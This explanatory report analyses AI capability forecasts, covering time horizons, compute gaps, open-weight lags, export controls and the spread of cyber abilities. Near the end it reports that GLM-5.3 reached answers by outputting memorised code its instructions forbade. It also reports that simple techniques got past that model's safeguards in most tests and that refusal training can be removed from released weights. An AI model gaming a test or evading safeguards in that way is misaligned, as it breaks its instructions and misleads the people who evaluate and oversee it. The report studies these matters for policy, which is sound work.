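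### Benchmark tasks and real work

All of these forecasts use tasks that a computer can score. Naam argues that they greatly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, citing internal data from two AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Converting capability index scores into METR-style horizons gives horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

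Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR found with its own engineers that experts in a particular field can be about ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it times. If the companies' figures reflect the time their own experts would need, accounting for that difference alone could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The rest could come from unclear goals, unfamiliar code and work that would pass automated tests but not a colleague's review.

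For a forecast, the horizon's growth rate matters more than the gap. At METR's recent rate, a horizon 33 times too long puts forecasts of real work off by about 22 months. At that same rate, the 80% horizon would take 3.3 years to grow from 16 minutes to one month (167 hours). But the curves fitted earlier to OpenAI's data gave an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March 2026 and 16 minutes in October. At that slower rate, reaching one month would take about 18 years.

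The slow estimate is weakly supported, because both 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data and the 50% horizon grew much faster. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks of the same length as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the uncertainty about real work is larger than the seven-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculated for a compute slowdown.

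METR accepts much of the criticism. In a note it lists among its rougher research, it warns that people who read benchmark scores naively may overestimate how useful agents are without human feedback or better prompting. In another such note, from January 2026, it responds to misinterpretations of the time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

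METR limited its main conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks and is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader work. It says the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers could make the estimate too high. But it also saw evidence that the estimate could be too low, since the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

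## Forecasts of the gap between large and small developers, and what follows for policy

Forecasting how far a small developer will trail a large one uses the same curves as forecasting progress, but with two paths of compute instead of one. In an example by Fogelson and colleagues that uses METR's time horizon, the gap grows rapidly when measured in hours of work but almost disappears when measured in success rates.

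### A worked example from METR's constants

Two developers start level in March 2023, at GPT-4. One triples its spending every year, while the other never raises its budget. With hardware and algorithms improving for both, effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year for the first and 3.8-fold for the second. The fixed-budget developer therefore moves along the frontier's path at a fraction

ρ = log 3.81 / log 11.43 ≈ 0.55

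of the frontier's speed. After five years it is where the frontier was after 2.75.

The frontier's 50% horizon in hours, t years after GPT-4, is

h(t) = 2^((12/7)·(t − 1.95))

The frontier developer's time horizon, h(t), doubles every seven months and passes one hour at t = 1.95 years, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At t = 5, the formula gives a horizon of 37.5 hours for the frontier developer and h(2.75) = 2.6 hours for the smaller one, a gap of about 35 hours.

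To estimate success rates, Fogelson and colleagues assume that the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon. Each doubling of the horizon then adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success. After five years the frontier's horizon is 5.2 doublings above one hour, so it completes 95.8% of one-hour tasks. The fixed-budget developer's horizon is 1.4 doublings above one hour, so it completes 69.3%, about 26 percentage points fewer.

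The table adds the ten-year figures and repeats the sum with METR's more recent doubling time of 130.8 days, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Doubling time | Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Gap in hours | Gap on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 35 | 26 points |
| 7 months | 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 14,000 | 3 points |
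| 130.8 days | 5 | 370 hours | 4.7 hours | 360 | 20 points |
| 130.8 days | 10 | 5.8 million hours | 950 hours | 5.8 million | 0.3 points |

Fogelson and colleagues call their figures stylized estimates, not forecasts, and the last row shows why. Its horizon of 5.8 million hours is about 2,900 years of full-time work, while METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The figures are useful for the direction of the effect, which is that faster progress widens the gap in hours and narrows the gap in success rates.

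The recalculation also keeps ρ at 0.55, which assumes that both developers speed up by the same proportion. If the horizon depends on effective compute as it did before, a doubling time of 130.8 days requires effective compute to grow about 53-fold a year. If all the additional growth comes from algorithms that everyone can use, ρ rises to 0.72 and the gap on one-hour tasks after five years is only 5 points. If the frontier developer keeps those algorithms secret, ρ falls to 0.34 and the gap is 60 points. This forecast therefore depends far more on whether the algorithms are kept secret than on the doubling time.

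The gap also depends on task length. With the seven-month doubling time, it peaks at 10 percentage points for four-minute tasks, 34 for one-hour tasks and 47 for four-hour tasks, and the peak comes later for longer tasks. The fixed-budget developer reaches a 50% success rate 1.6 years after the frontier on one-hour tasks and 5.1 years after it on one-month tasks (167 hours). Success rates on any given task eventually converge, but there are always longer tasks on which the gap is just starting to open.

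### Cheap models and small models

Gundlach and colleagues compared their 2025 model of the loss gap with scores on MMLU-Pro, with mixed results. The scores of the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens converged remarkably on those of the best models overall. But when they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

A growing gap in 2025 would still fit their model of training compute. Models with seven billion parameters were state of the art around 2023, which puts the predicted peak around 2027. But the largest gap in the MMLU-Pro data came in 2023–2024, which their model doesn't predict. Parameter counts are also a poor guide, since developers now train small models on far more data than they used to, or on the outputs of larger models.

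The price comparison converges faster because it tracks what a customer can buy, and the customer doesn't have to train the model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget pays for running a model nine times as large each year. Training a model nine times as large, with proportionally more data, takes 81 times the compute, but the developer pays for that. The customer can soon afford the best model on sale. The gap in access can therefore close while the gap in the ability to train widens, and a policy aimed at one gap may not affect the other.

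### How far open-weight models trail

Most recent evidence compares closed models with open-weight ones and measures the gap in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship open-weight models trailed by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) at launch, so there is no steady trend.

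The size of the lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since.

The choice of test matters more. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability and found a lag about twice as long as Kimi's. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks but 8–10 months on eight private ones. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth.

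*Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) reported a gap of about 7 points on the general capabilities index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a gap of 8 points for the period since January 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points, so a four-month lag looks too short. The mismatch probably arises because closed models advance in jumps. One release can pass ten levels in a day, and the lag is then counted from that day whether an open-weight model later reaches the lowest of those levels or the highest.

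These lags also start from public release dates. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and thezvi notes that OpenAI's record of loss shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. If a company keeps a model private for three months before release, a public lag of three months is actually six.

### Why the lag hasn't grown

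None of this tests the theorem about meek metrics, because open-weight developers don't have fixed budgets. A fixed-budget developer falls further behind every year, whereas a constant lag means both groups' effective compute grows at about the same rate.

If effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, a developer four months behind has 2.3 times less of it than the leader, and one seven months behind has 4.1 times less. The difference in actual compute is larger. Ho (2026) writes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a tenfold difference is typical, the followers get roughly two to four times as much out of their compute as the leaders do.

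Ho considers three ways they might do that. Inventing better algorithms probably favours the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying the leaders' methods helps, and academics came close to reproducing the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But leaders copy too. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers most. Ho weakly guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Distillation and copying mainly help a developer catch up and are unlikely to help it overtake the leaders.

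All of this could change soon, because leading developers can keep their best models private, which prevents followers from distilling them. They can also use those models to speed up their own research.

### One lag, three gaps

A lag of four months can be consistent with a shrinking, constant or growing gap. The table assumes that the frontier's horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 130.8 days, and that the follower stays four months behind. Success rates come from the same S-curve as before.

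| Year | Gap on one-hour tasks | Gap on the capability index | Gap in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 points | 4.7 points | 0.5 hours |
| 2 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points | 23 hours |
| 4 | 0.1 points | 4.7 points | 1,100 hours |

In year 4, reports that open models had caught up, kept pace or fallen far behind would all be accurate.

The amount of progress made in a month also varies, so the capability gap can grow even when the lag in months shrinks. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, estimates that the model lags by at least four months and most likely about six, fewer than before, "but the months are denser now". A six-month lag equals 0.9 doublings of the time horizon if horizons double every seven months, and 1.4 doublings at the recent rate.

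Fitted growth rates are an even less reliable basis for a forecast. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla fitted METR's data and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Horizons doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in the second half of 2027. That forecast assumes that whatever speeds up open models would keep working after they take the lead. Distillation wouldn't, because there would be no stronger model to learn from. Mozilla also advocates for open models, and its technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

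### Does spending buy a lasting advantage?

Gundlach and colleagues concluded in 2025 that perhaps no developer can hold a large advantage in the long run through capital alone. This follows if performance is measured by loss, but not if it is measured by task length. Fogelson and colleagues now say that the commercial case for ever larger training runs depends on which metrics developers can charge for.

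A customer might need 90% success on one-hour tasks and have no use for anything better. In the worked example with a seven-month doubling time, the frontier developer reaches that level 4.1 years after GPT-4, and the fixed-budget developer reaches it after 7.5 years. The frontier developer can charge this customer a premium for 3.4 years if the fixed-budget developer is its only competitor, but for only four months if another competitor is four months behind. It must recover its costs in that time or find customers with harder tasks.

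Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes a similar market, in which the cost of a task falls steeply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks. Some figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, fit this description. Tom's Hardware, citing the Linux Foundation, reports that closed providers took 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter were open-weight. The two figures cover different periods and only one marketplace, but they suggest that customers use open models for high-volume work and pay for frontier models where they need them.

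When only rank matters, as when a contract goes to the best model, a frontier developer can keep winning even on a metric where scores have almost converged. How often it wins depends on how small a difference the test can detect. After ten years in the worked example, the frontier model completes 99.97% of one-hour tasks and the weaker model completes 97.4%. On a test of 20 such tasks, the frontier model scores higher about 41% of the time and nearly always ties otherwise. On a test of 1,000 tasks, it almost always wins. If a buyer used the 20-task test and broke ties at random, the weaker model would win about three contracts in ten.

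Small performance gaps can matter even more between direct opponents. Gundlach and colleagues note that an agent can look for situations its competitor doesn't know, so a small difference in average performance may decide most encounters. Military uses, trading and cyberattacks are all adversarial in this way. In such fields the relevant metric is closer to playing strength than to accuracy, and heavy spending could continue to bring an advantage.

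### Export controls and compute thresholds

Export controls on chips are based on the assumption that a country with less compute will stay behind. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this is true only where unbounded performance matters. On a bounded metric, the restricted country eventually catches up if its hardware and algorithms keep improving exponentially, even at a slower rate.

The effect of compute controls also depends on their form. Suppose controls cut a rival's compute to a tenth, but it then grows as fast as everyone else's. If effective compute grows 11.4-fold a year, the rival stays 11 months behind, and at METR's recent rate its time horizon stays at about a sixth of the frontier's. If controls instead stop the growth of the rival's compute spending, it becomes a fixed-budget developer, and the delay lengthens every year. To keep lengthening the delay, controls have to keep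 tightening in step with the frontier's spending.

Late 2026 offers an early test of these forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese companies, that Zhipu allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. The article forecasts that the Chinese lag will grow from 3–6 months to as much as 9 months.

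The nine-month gap is a forecast. Raschka's figure for the best Chinese model was still about three months, and it would reach nine in early June 2027 if no better open-weight model appeared before then. How large the gap looks also depends on the scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on the index that Tom's Hardware cites, but they score 368 and 337 on the index Raschka uses, which the same company designed for comparisons over time.

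Ho is unsure about the longer run. Chinese developers may smuggle chips, rent them abroad or get better ones from domestic makers. Even a temporary delay may be useful if the country imposing the controls uses the time.

Rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute become outdated sooner. The EU set such a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since withdrawn, set one at 10²⁶. If algorithms and data improve 2.8-fold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in 2.2 years. Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the higher threshold already excludes many frontier models.

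Distillation also gets around these thresholds, because current rules typically count only the compute used to train the student model. In an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI still sees a use for thresholds, because a regulator can know a model's training compute before training starts and audit it afterwards. Thresholds can help regulators choose which models to examine more closely, but they can't establish that a model below the threshold is harmless.

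### Dangerous abilities that spread

Some abilities cause most of their harm as soon as a model has them, and further improvement adds little. Fogelson and colleagues cite reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Metrics for such abilities are bounded, so developers with modest budgets should eventually reach the harmful level.

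In cybersecurity, advanced capabilities reached an open-weight model within months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests.

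The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other tests support the general picture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, trailed closed models by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

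The gap can disappear on a bounded test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial in which models searched for vulnerabilities that the testers had planted in web applications. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index, but the vulnerability test is the relevant measure for an attacker who only needs to break into an ordinary web application.

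Forecasts based on developers with fixed budgets overestimate how much time defenders have. In the worked example, a small developer needs years to reach the frontier's old level, but it doesn't have to train a model if a richer developer publishes one. A single release gives the ability to everyone with the hardware to run the model. AISI stresses that a release is irreversible, since nobody can withdraw the copies or monitor their use.

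Hardware slows the spread somewhat. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 includes at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. This obstacle is also temporary, because Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

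AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair weaknesses first. That works for weaknesses that defenders can fix once, but *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind that recurs. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A head start of a few months doesn't prevent such attacks, because every new fix opens another short window, so defenders would have to deliver updates faster.

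Other aspects of misuse, including the number of targets, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to an active defender, are unbounded or depend on rank. For these, wide access to models might help either attackers or defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in. Its chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Classifying the metrics can help predict whether both sides will have similar models, but not which side will gain more from them.

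### Alignment with many near-frontier systems

If abilities spread, the future depends on a population of capable systems, and Fogelson and colleagues ask which property of that population matters. On a pessimistic view, it is the alignment of the worst system, because one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe. A more optimistic view is that well-aligned systems can together contain a bad one, which makes average alignment matter instead.

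Increasing the number of systems raises the risk on the first view and lowers it on the second. Suppose each system independently has a 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The chance that at least one is dangerous, which matters on the first view, is 3% with three systems and 63% with 100. The chance that most are dangerous, which matters on the second, is tiny with three systems and practically zero with 100.

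However, the risks may well not be independent, because systems that learned from the same leader's outputs may share its flaws. If each system still has a 1% chance of being dangerous, shared flaws make it less likely that at least one is dangerous but more likely that most are. This weakens both the case against having many systems and the case for it.

The worst system may also be a model that someone other than its developer modified after release. AISI notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. On the pessimistic view, then, good alignment at release isn't enough.

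Some tests already show that a capable model may not reliably follow instructions. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In a separate test, it repeatedly reached correct answers by outputting code from memory, which the instructions forbade. A test that scored only the answers would have missed this. The article gives no comparable result for closed models, so it isn't evidence that open-weight models are worse aligned.

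### Harm before the gap closes

The gap between large and small developers can stay wide for years even if it eventually closes. In the worked example, again with a seven-month doubling time, the gap on four-hour tasks stays above 20 points for about five and a half years. A government that regulated as if abilities had already spread would be mistaken throughout that period.

Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window". While only a few organisations have the most capable models, regulators have few companies to watch, and those companies can learn to handle the models safely before they are widely available. A careful developer that invests faster gets more time for safety research. But the same lead lets a small group accumulate power, and that group may not be careful.

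Fogelson and colleagues warn that developers with an enduring advantage could dictate terms of use and restrict applications that hurt their own interests. A temporary advantage might become lasting if the leader uses it to buy up scarce chips or obtain favourable rules. If that stops the smaller developer's effective compute from growing, the gap may stay open even on a test with a maximum score of 100%.
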